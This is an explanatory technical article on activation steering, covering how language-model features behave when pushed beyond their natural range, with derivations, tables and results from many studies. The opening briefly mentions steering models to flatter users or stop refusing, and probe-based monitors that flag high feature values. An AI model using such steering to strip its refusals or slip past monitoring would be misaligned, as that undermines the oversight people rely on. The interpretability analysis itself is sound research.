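# How language models behave when internal features take magnitudes never seen in training

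## What does it mean for an internal feature to be larger than anything in training?

Large language models represent many properties of a text, such as its topic, its mood or whether a request calls for a refusal, partly as directions in the space of their internal activations. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along one of these directions while it runs, for example to make it mention bridges, flatter the user or stop refusing requests. This technique, called activation steering, needs no retraining, and many researchers hope to use it to control models. Others monitor the same directions and flag high values. In both uses, the value along a direction will sometimes fall outside the range seen in training, and there is no guarantee that behaviour learned within that range will continue beyond it.

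### Activations, features and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, computes a vector of numbers and revises it layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers do not overwrite it. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, in two steps that Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write roughly like this:

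h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Attention carries information between tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Norm is a normalization layer (LayerNorm or RMSNorm), which rescales an activation to a standard size. It rescales only the copy that enters each computation, so the sum can grow with depth, and usually does.

A feature is a direction v in this space that represents some property. If v has length 1, the feature's value is the projection p = v·h, which measures how far the activation h extends along v. The values a feature takes on ordinary inputs are its natural range. One way to find a direction with little compute is to run the model on examples with and without the property, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, does this for sycophancy,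 refusal and five other behaviours.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million features. Their reconstruction of an activation x is

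x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) Wᵢ

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength on this input, which is never negative. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active. The strength fᵢ is a close relative of the projection but not the same number, because the autoencoder computes it with separate weights and an offset.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. For an art installation based on Conrad's *Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict how stormy a passage is, from calm to hurricane (*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*). A linear probe's score keeps rising without limit as an activation moves further along the probe's direction, regardless of what text the model produces.

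### Adding, clamping and capping

There are three common ways to change a feature while the model runs. For a direction v of length 1 they are:

- Adding: h ← h + αv, which turns the projection p into p + α. The number α is the steering coefficient and v the steering vector.
- Clamping: h ← h + (c − p)v, which sets the projection to c whatever it was before.
- Capping: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v, which turns p into min(p, τ) and leaves every activation below the limit τ alone.

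*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sets adding and capping side by side in this form, together with a floor, the mirror image of a cap, which lifts low values up to τ. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the floor version as a safety method and call it capping too. On two tokens with different starting values the operations part ways quickly:

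| Projection before | Add 20 | Clamp to 22 | Cap at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| 15 | 35 | 22 | 11 |

Adding a steering vector increases a feature from its existing value, so the same α can leave the feature near its natural range on one token and push it far past that range on another. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, suspected this when he steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the Eiffel Tower. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower in more answers than adding did, with no loss of fluency, though he notes that an earlier benchmark on Google's Gemma models found the opposite.

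To clamp a feature with a sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues replace that feature's strength in the sum above with a chosen value and leave unchanged the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

### Four units for the strength of a push

Studies report steering strength in four main units, and what looks extreme in one can look mild in another.

The raw coefficient α is the most common measure of size and the least informative. The vector added to the model's activations has length |α|·‖v‖, and ‖v‖ depends on how the researchers built v. Wei and colleagues, for example, multiply their coefficient by a difference of averages without rescaling it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list the most likely next tokens at α = 200, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varies α from 1 to 20, but readers can't tell from these values alone which study added the longer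 vector.

Fixing the length of v does not solve the problem, because the activation it is added to also varies in size. Louapre found that the typical length of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B is roughly the layer's number, so a vector of length 8 is about as long as the whole activation at layer 8 and about a third as long at layer 24. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a much more sudden increase in a two-billion-parameter model, from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 two layers later. Activations also get longer as models get bigger, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which adds that unnormalized coefficients remain the convention. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one fixed α would be a negligible edit in one place and an overwhelming one in another.

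Relative strength repairs this. Raj defines it as

η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the average length of unsteered activations at the layer in question. An η of 0.1 means that the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, plot their results on such a scale. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* divides by the length of the particular token's activation instead of the average. On most tokens that hardly matters. It matters a great deal on the few that carry massive activations, values orders of magnitude above the rest which models produce by themselves. Some methods have no η at all: those that rotate an activation, for example, have an angle as their dial.

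Relative strength doesn't account for how far the feature itself normally moves, so even an η of 1 can be far outside the feature's usual range. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with an emotion such as fear, activations at the chosen layers had average lengths of 244 to 391, while the difference between emotional and neutral inputs had a length of 33 to 59. A push at η = 1 would therefore have been about seven times as long as that difference.

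The two remaining units compare a push with the strengths recorded for that feature. Templeton and colleagues count in multiples of the largest strength they observed. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and found that values around 100 usually produced nonsense. Louapre's feature, in Llama, had an observed maximum of 4.77, so five to ten times the maximum would have been roughly 25 to 50. But his best coefficient was 8.5, and above 20 the output was almost always gibberish. He found the reason for the discrepancy unclear. Part of it may be that 25 to 50 is about two to three times the length of the entire activation at his layer. If a feature's largest strength in Claude 3 Sonnet is a smaller share of the activation's length, ten times the maximum there could be a gentler push than five times the maximum in Llama,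 but the published figures don't show whether this is the case.

The other choice of unit is the standard deviation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) estimates how much activations vary along a "truthful" direction and shifts them by α standard deviations. This works well for a direction on which every token has some value, but it is misleading for the sparse features of an autoencoder, which are zero nearly all the time. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature is active on 0.007% of tokens, so its standard deviation can be at most about 0.04, and an ordinary mention of the tower lies over a hundred standard deviations from the mean. His best setting of 8.5 is thus about half the size of a typical activation vector, 1.8 times the feature's observed maximum, and more than 200 standard deviations.

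*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used both kinds of unit to steer the same type of feature. Its standardized step changed the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02 to 0.09%. At five times the maximum activation, the breakdown rate was 39% to 74%, depending on the group of features.

### Three ways to be out of range

"Larger than anything in training" can describe three situations. A single feature's value may exceed its natural range, the whole activation vector may be unusually long, regardless of its direction, or every feature may have an ordinary value but in a combination that never occurs. For example, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms are both unremarkable in adults, but hardly anyone has both. Researchers call the region that ordinary inputs occupy the activation manifold, and a point can lie off it even when every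 individual measure is within its usual range.

Unusual combinations of features occur in practice, because steering tends to change one feature without changing the others that normally fire with it. Templeton and colleagues generally had to clamp features beyond their observed range to get interesting effects. Their guess is that the clamped feature has to produce alone an effect that several related features normally produce together, so the extreme value would partly compensate for the missing ones.

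It is hard to tell whether even a single value is out of range, because nobody records a feature over the full training data. Researchers take a sample, and the largest value in a sample is almost always smaller than the largest value overall. If n sampled tokens and N further tokens come from the same distribution, the expected number of further tokens that exceed the sample's maximum is N/(n + 1). With a sample of ten million tokens and a training set of ten trillion (round figures, for illustration), about a million training tokens would exceed it. We can't calculate from this formula how far they would exceed it, because that depends on how slowly the tail of the distribution thins out. The sample may also be distributed differently from the training data. For example, Templeton and colleagues drew their text examples from public datasets that contained none of the dialogues used to fine-tune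 Claude.

Even a modest claim about the tail requires a lot of data. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), it takes 59 independent ordinary cases to be 95% confident that at most 5% of ordinary cases exceed the largest of them. Lowering that 5% to one in a million raises the requirement to about three million cases. A value slightly above a sample's maximum is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, but ten times the maximum is much stronger evidence unless the tail is very heavy. Percentiles nearer the middle vary far less from sample to sample. Lu and colleagues set their limit at the 25th percentile of 912,000 samples, so their method changes many normal values.

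### A feature can be extreme in an activation of normal length

Suppose an activation of length 50 has a projection of 2 on a unit direction v, and the feature's natural values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Adding 20v raises the projection to 22, about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the feature's values followed a bell curve, fewer than one ordinary token in 50 billion would have a value that high.

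Adding along v changes the activation's overall length only slightly. The part of the activation at right angles to v stays the same, with a squared length of 50² − 2² = 2,496. Raising the projection onto v from 2 to 22 therefore increases the overall length from 50 to √(2,496 + 22²) = √2,980, or about 54.6, an increase of 9%. A check on overall length would most likely not flag this activation. A normalization layer would not undo the change either, because scaling the activation back to length 50 only lowers the projection from 22 to about 20.2, which is still six standard deviations from the mean.

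A feature usually leaves its own range long before the activation as a whole becomes unusually long. When a small vector is added at right angles to the activation, the relative growth in the activation's length is about half the square of the ratio between the vector's length and the activation's. Here η is 0.4. For the fear direction in *FearCaut-Qwen*, adding the entire contrast at right angles to the activation would lengthen it by only about 1%.

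### What could happen out there

Beyond the natural range, each further unit of the feature could add the same effect on behaviour. The effect could instead saturate, levelling off while the feature keeps growing. Or the model's behaviour could break down, with output that is no longer coherent, relevant or accurate.

One push can produce several of these outcomes, because each outcome describes a single measurement and a push has many measurable effects. The outcome can also depend on the scale. Suppose each step of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a word, starting from even odds. The log-odds grow in proportion to the number of steps, without limit, but the word's probability saturates, rising from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%.

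Real models diverge in the same way. As α grows, Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that the probabilities of most single words tied to a concept rise and then fall, while the probability that the concept appears at all mostly follows an S-shaped curve. The model's average error on ordinary text grows with the square of α at first and then flattens. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* the intended trait peaks at moderate coefficients, but coherence and relevance decline from the start. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds a fourth category to the usual three, the "mode switch", for features whose effect reverses direction while the text stays coherent.

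## Do neural networks in general continue a trend, level off or blow up outside their training range?

Neural networks can do any of these, and the training data alone do not determine which. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples equally well and give different outputs everywhere else. What a network does out there depends on its architecture, which fixes the functions it can compute, and on its learning dynamics, meaning which of the well-fitting settings gradient descent reaches from a random start. (Gradient descent is the standard training procedure. It repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.)

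Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single attention head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token one place before the last. One version learned a separate vector for every position. The vectors for positions beyond the sixteenth were never used in training, so their gradient was exactly zero at every step and the data did not constrain them. They kept their random starting values or, if the training procedure also shrank all weights slightly, moved towards zero. Accuracy was 100% at trained lengths and about 7% at longer ones, where guessing gives 5%. A second version encoded positions by rotation, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. The rule it learned carried over to longer sequences, and accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

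The same weights process a feature whether its magnitude is 5 or 50, so what the network learned at 5 affects how it handles 50.

### Straight lines, certainty and constants

The older theory mostly concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes one linear function, plus a constant, in each. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate.

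*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes nearly certain of one class as an input is scaled up in almost every direction. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the last region, each score follows its own straight line, so the class with the steepest line pulls away from the others and its probability tends to 1. The proof requires the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

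How soon the straight line begins, and whether it is the right one, was the subject of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. For a two-layer ReLU network f and any direction v, they proved that

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The proof assumes squared error and an idealized kind of training, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths, straight lines fitted the predictions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from just outside the training range. The networks extrapolated correctly when the true function was itself linear and the training data covered all directions. When one input dimension had been constant throughout training, they got even linear functions wrong.

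Most transformers use smoother units than ReLU, such as GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small networks to x² between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. ReLU networks continue roughly along the tangent at the edge, which on the right is 6x − 9. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at both edges of the training range. The GELU network grew without limit on both sides, but only linearly, and at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but the network grew on both because some of its units grow to the left and others to the right.

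In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead that predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. The constant was close to the best single answer possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the overall frequency of each class. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that lined up poorly with the next layer's weights, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to fool the network, were among the exceptions. Their theory covers ReLU networks whose inputs have a length of at most 1.

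This restriction on length largely explains why the results can all be true. Hein and Xu take an input and make it longer, while Kang and colleagues used rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, which are unfamiliar but not especially large. In a ReLU network without bias terms, making an input ten times as long makes the output ten times as large, so a network whose output is close to zero for an unfamiliar input of length 1 can still produce a huge output for a long one. Rocha and colleagues instead explain the difference by architecture. They expect divergence in networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization, and say that softmax outputs, normalization layers and high-dimensional inputs cause the drift toward a constant.

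### One normalization layer bounds the output

The effect of normalization has a proof of its own. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width, trained with squared error until they converge. Their results concern the expected output, averaged over random starting weights. In this limit a trained network behaves like a much simpler object, a weighted sum over the training examples xᵢ:

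E[f(x)] = Σ aᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. It depends only on the architecture. The weights aᵢ depend on the training data and the kernel but not on the new input x, so the output can grow far from the data only if the kernel grows.

Without normalization it grows, and for ReLU networks it grows in proportion to the length of x. The growth could still cancel out, since some of the weights aᵢ may be negative. Ziomek and colleagues therefore construct a training set in which the angle between any two inputs is less than 90°, and show that the terms do not cancel along at least one direction. This proves that the expected output has no upper limit for some finite training set (Theorem 3.1). It does not prove the same for every training set.

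A single LayerNorm anywhere in the network changes the kernel. Θ(x, x) becomes a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate as x gets longer, so it never exceeds some constant C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |Θ(x, xᵢ)| cannot exceed C either, which gives

|E[f(x)]| ≤ C · Σ |aᵢ|

for every input, however far away. Theorem 3.3 states that such a bound exists for any training set, and an appendix extends it from ReLU to GELU and similar units. The bound may be loose. If the normalization comes right after the first linear layer, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through a slightly softened version of the angle between them. Making x longer in a fixed direction changes this quantity less and less, so the output should settle at a value.

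The guarantee depends on how the network was trained. For one finite network with fixed weights, a bound follows almost automatically if every path to the output runs through the normalization layer, because later layers only receive vectors of a standard size. But arbitrarily large weights can also fit the training data perfectly, so the largest output over all inputs and all weight settings that minimize the training error can be infinite, even with LayerNorm (Proposition 3.4). In the theory, gradient descent from a standard random start rules out such large weights.

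Ziomek and colleagues then tested real networks on three one-dimensional functions: a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The networks had two layers of 128 ReLU units, and each result is an average over five random seeds. Plain networks, without LayerNorm, continued the local trend they had at the edge of the data. Networks with LayerNorm quickly levelled off, and it made little difference whether the LayerNorm came before the first layer, the last layer or every layer. Only the plain networks therefore extrapolated the straight line correctly.

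The normalized networks did better on a more practical task. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. R² was about 0.50 with LayerNorm and 0.31 without, although all the networks had scored about 0.6 on proteins of familiar size. The network without LayerNorm made more extreme predictions, which were usually inaccurate on this task. The researchers caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

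### Attention scores beyond the trained context length

Language models can reach out-of-range internal values without any steering, simply by reading a text longer than those they trained on. In an attention layer, each token's query vector is compared with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and the resulting scores determine how much weight each earlier token gets. Most open models encode position by rotation, a method called RoPE. It turns pairs of entries in both vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. For two tokens s places apart, the score is a sum of waves:

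a(s) = Σ Aⱼ cos(sθⱼ + φⱼ)

The speeds θⱼ are fixed, while the amplitudes Aⱼ and phases φⱼ depend on the two tokens. In the original LLaMA 7B, which was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the fastest pair completes about 326 turns over that length and the slowest turns by 14 degrees. Longer texts take the slow pairs to angles they never reached in training. According to *Beyond Real* (2025), some of the slow pairs' sine and cosine factors become negative only beyond the trained length.

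The score can't exceed the sum of the amplitudes, but this bound is little help. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, fitted a sum of this form to random points. The fitted curve's values stayed roughly between −1 and 1 over the first 2,048 distances but exceeded 8,000 outside that range. The curve shows what is possible, but it was not measured in a real model. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, measured Llama 2 and found that its largest attention scores rose well above their usual values once texts exceeded the training length of about 4,000 tokens.

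The effect on the output was large. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Llama 2's perplexity on scientific papers rose from 3.8 at the trained length to about 8,500 at twice that length. Chen and colleagues saw LLaMA 7B's perplexity rise from 7.2 to over 1,000, a level they compare to that of an untrained model.

Their remedy, position interpolation, fits a longer text into the trained range. To extend the context from L to L′ tokens, it replaces position m with m·L/L′. All angles then stay within the range seen in training, although many fall between the values that occurred there. This brought LLaMA 7B's perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20 without further training, and to 6.95 after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Without the rescaling, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning extended the usable context only from 2,048 to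 2,560 tokens. The model performed much better with unfamiliar values between the trained ones than with values beyond them.

Squeezing every wave equally makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Later methods are more selective (Li 2026, *Position Encoding in Transformers*). *YaRN* (2023) fully rescales only the waves too slow to complete a turn in training, leaves the fast ones unchanged and partly rescales those in between. LongRoPE searches for a separate factor for each wave. Among recent open models, Qwen3.6 has a YaRN setting that extends its context from 262,000 tokens to about a million, while Kimi K3 uses no explicit position encoding.

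A model can still use text poorly when the angles stay in range. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN without further training to texts up to twice the trained length. Perplexity stayed flat even though the model could not retrieve information from far back. It performed about as well as a model that had received only the most recent part of the text.

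Fixing one quantity can also push another out of range. Han and colleagues prove that if attention scores stay bounded while the text keeps growing, attention spreads more and more thinly over the tokens. They therefore cap the distance and let each token attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which brought Llama 2's perplexity at twice the trained length down to 3.3. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) derives a more basic limit. Under its conditions, there is a text length beyond which a given comparison between two tokens must fail, either because its result flips too often with position alone or because it barely responds when the tokens move by one place.

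### From unusual inputs to unusual states inside a network

Except for the results on attention scores, these results are about unusual inputs to a whole network, whereas steering creates an unusual state in the middle of one. One way to connect the two is to treat the layers after the steering point as a separate network, whose training inputs were the activations that earlier layers produced.

The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues does not directly cover this smaller network. In a transformer, the residual stream runs past the normalization layers inside each block, so a large added vector can bypass them. Real language models also have finite width, train on a different error measure, and often use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. Their outputs are probably still bounded, because most current transformers normalize the residual stream once more just before they compute next-token scores. With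 fixed weights, these scores therefore cannot grow forever, and they approach a limit as the added vector grows along one direction.

We can infer little from a limit at infinity about the strengths people use. As in the earlier worked example, a push can take a feature far outside its natural range while normalization barely weakens the push. Between that strength and the limit, the effect on behaviour could grow, flatten or reverse without contradicting any of these theorems.

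The drift to a constant that Kang and colleagues describe is an even weaker guide to how oversteered models behave. It comes from signals that shrink because later layers hardly respond to them, whereas steering with a large coefficient lengthens the activation vector, usually along a direction chosen because later layers do respond to it. So there is no particular reason to expect an oversteered model to fall back on a default output, such as predicting each token at its overall frequency in the training text.

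If a network's outputs drift towards a constant outside its training range, that constant is not necessarily a safe one. Kang and colleagues gave image classifiers the option to abstain, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As the images got noisier, the outputs of two networks each drifted towards a constant. One network had learned to predict the rewards, and it abstained more and more because abstaining had the best average reward in training. The other was an ordinary classifier that had only learned to name classes, so it never abstained, however noisy the images.

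Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates even a linear rule reliably only if its training data cover all directions. This is probably the most useful result for steering, because activations stay near the activation manifold and so don't cover all directions. Steering often pushes them off the manifold, where the model may smoothly continue the wrong trend.

Attention scores at untrained positions are a closer parallel to steering because they are internal to a real language model. But an overlong text disturbs attention in every layer at once, while steering usually adds a vector at one layer or a few. The collapse at twice the trained length shows that going modestly out of range can make a model fail, but it is a poor estimate of how far a single feature can be pushed.

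## What happens inside a transformer when one direction is pushed without limit?

When one direction is pushed without limit, the model's output stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a vector added at every token, in models that normalize the input to each block and normalize the residual stream again before computing next-token scores. They also give a formula for the scores the model approaches (Proposition 4.1).

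### Why the added vector outgrows everything else

Suppose we add αv to an activation h, and n layers follow. Write F for everything that one layer, attention and feed-forward part together, adds to the residual stream. Numbering the activations from the steering point gives

h₀ = h + αv

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + F(hₖ)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so after the last one

hₙ = h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) = F(h₀) + … + F(hₙ₋₁) collects the output of all later layers. It depends on α because those layers read the steered stream.

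R(α) cannot grow without limit, because the layers read only a normalized copy of the stream. For RMSNorm this copy is

Norm(h) = √d · (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ γ

where d is the number of entries in h, γ is a learned scale for each entry and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the length, so a layer receives a vector of about the same size whether the stream has length 50 or 50 million. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from such inputs, and the feed-forward part applies a fixed continuous function. (Many feed-forward blocks would respond to a longer input with the square of its length, but here the input can't get longer.) With fixed weights, each layer's contribution therefore has a ceiling, and so does the sum of finitely many contributions.

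The term αv, by contrast, reaches the last layer at full length, since blocks in this layout (called pre-norm, and used by most current models according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026)) normalize only their own inputs. There the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, or logits, are

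y(α) = Norm(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

For positive α we can divide the vector inside Norm by α without changing the result, because Norm ignores length. This leaves v + (h + R(α))/α. The numerator of the fraction is bounded, so the fraction tends to zero, and

y(α) → Norm(v) Wᵀ as α → +∞

The same steps with −v give the limit for large negative α. Neither limit contains h, so neither depends on the prompt. With RMSNorm, the two limits are negatives of each other, so the most likely tokens at one extreme are the least likely at the other.

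*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that normalization inside the blocks alone does not bound a transformer's predictions, so the final normalization is essential here. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with no normalization. Its scores grow in proportion to α, so in the limit all the probability is on the token that v favours most, or on several tokens if they tie. With final normalization, the gaps between scores stop growing, so many tokens can keep some probability in the limit.

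### How fast the prompt fades

Take an activation of length 50 at right angles to v, let v have length 1, and ignore R(α) for now. After the push the activation's length is √(50² + α²). Normalization divides everything by this length, which leaves the original activation with a share of 50/√(50² + α²) and the steering vector with a share of α/√(50² + α²):

| α | Length before normalization | Share of the original activation | Share of the steering vector |
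|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 53.9 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 111.8 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 502.5 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1. An activation length of 50 is realistic, since *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports about that value for layer 10 of models running at 16-bit precision. It reports about 430 for a Qwen model compressed to four bits, where α = 50 would leave the original activation with a share of 0.99.

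The output saturates because the steering vector's share can't exceed 1. That share reaches 0.89 at α = 100, and raising α to 500 adds only 0.10, while the original activation's share falls by 0.35. In general, a small increase in α lowers the original activation's share α/50 times as much as it raises the steering vector's. Past α = 50, more steering therefore removes information about the prompt faster than it strengthens the intended direction.

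Saturation and breakdown are thus the same event measured in two ways. Once the steering vector makes up nearly all of the normalized activation, scores for how strongly the output expresses the concept level off, and the model gets worse at predicting text because little information about the context is left. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used another language model to judge whether outputs expressed the concept. Any word linked to the concept counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model that only repeated "joyful" would get full marks. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) recorded both kinds of measurement in a single sweep on Gemma 2 2B and found that the steering effect levelled off as α grew, while perplexity and repetition got sharply worse.

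Including R(α) changes the numbers but not the outcome. At moderate strengths, later layers still pass on information about the prompt. As α grows, their normalized inputs all approach Norm(v). If the same vector is added to every token, attention averages nearly identical vectors, so its weights barely affect the result and R(α) loses its dependence on the prompt too. The steering vector still has to outgrow R(α), though, and since activations usually get longer with depth, that can take a stronger push than the table suggests.

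Many researchers steer at strengths far from this limit. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses vectors 0.09 to 0.14 times as long as the activation, which leaves the original activation's share at 0.99 or above. Even very weak steering can do damage, though. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found that 1% of the typical activation length was the most that could be added to Qwen2.5-7B before its multiplication accuracy fell by more than five points. At that strength the original activation's share is above 0.9999, so the damage must come from how later layers respond to the added direction, not from the rescaling.

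### Models use the same mechanism to lower their confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found the same rescaling in unsteered models (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024). Some neurons in the last feed-forward block, which they call entropy neurons, write large vectors along directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. These vectors barely change the scores directly, but they lengthen the activation, so the final LayerNorm shrinks the rest of it and the scores move closer together. The top prediction usually stays the same but gets a lower probability.

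To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as Llama 2 7B.

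These neurons also show that pushing a direction to the limit doesn't always produce confident output about one concept. If someone steered along a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, the formula implies that all tokens would get almost equal scores, apart from any constant that the normalization layer adds, and the model would pick tokens nearly at random. Steering along a vector that lines up closely with one token's row in W would make the model predict that token with high confidence, if the row is long enough.

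### Tests at large strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Steering raised cross-entropy, but the increase levelled off when α was large in either direction, as the proposition implies.

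The height of the plateau follows from the formula too. If a model assigns token z the same probability q(z) in every context, its cross-entropy is

−Σ p(z) log q(z)

where p(z) is how often z occurs in the text. This is smallest when q equals p, which means predicting every token at its overall frequency. A model steered towards joy gives far too much probability to words about happiness, so its plateau should lie above that minimum. It should predict text worse than a simple table of word frequencies does.

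The most likely tokens also fit the formula. At α = 200, they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy; "destruction", "terror" and "murderous" for evil; and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The published lists contain only whole words selected from the top ten, so the output looks tidier than it was. In some runs, the most likely token was a full stop or a dash. At α = −200, none of the top tokens the researchers plotted were related to the concept, which fits the formula's limit in the negative direction. When they repeated the experiment with the steering vector scaled to a standard length and α as high as 2,000, a few tokens again came to dominate.

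Steering an early layer produced dominant tokens that were less often related to the concept. The formula suggests this is because W acts directly on v in the limit, whereas a vector from an early layer normally passes through many more layers first. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) applied the same readout, normalization followed by the unembedding matrix, to steering vectors trained to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Vectors from low and middle layers gave diffuse predictions, yet they improved the model more than vectors from layers near the output did. At ordinary strengths, much of a vector's useful effect therefore seems to come from how later layers respond to it. That response is part of R(α), which becomes negligible in the limit.

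If the output no longer depends on the question, scores on a multiple-choice test should fall to chance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards evil and found that performance got worse as α grew on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to about 100 times its maximum, the model produced nonsense, including one token repeated indefinitely. The formula predicts such repetition when one token's score is far above the rest. But Anthropic has not published the model's architecture, so we can't check whether the proposition applies to it.

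### What changes when the conditions don't hold

The proof requires a nonzero vector v at every token, and normalization before every block and before the readout. With LayerNorm, the entries of v also can't all be equal, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's entries and would erase such a vector.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the normalization layers of GPT-2 models one by one with division by a constant, fine-tuning as they went. On text like the fine-tuning data, the largest model had a cross-entropy of 2.51, close to the 2.48 of a copy fine-tuned with its normalization intact. On a broader collection of text, its average cross-entropy was 130.2, against 2.44 for the original GPT-2. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only 10.8. A very small number of sequences caused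 the whole difference, and the average fell to 2.40 once the researchers removed sequences with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data. The experiment tested unfamiliar text rather than steering, but the errors lacked the ceiling that normalization provides.

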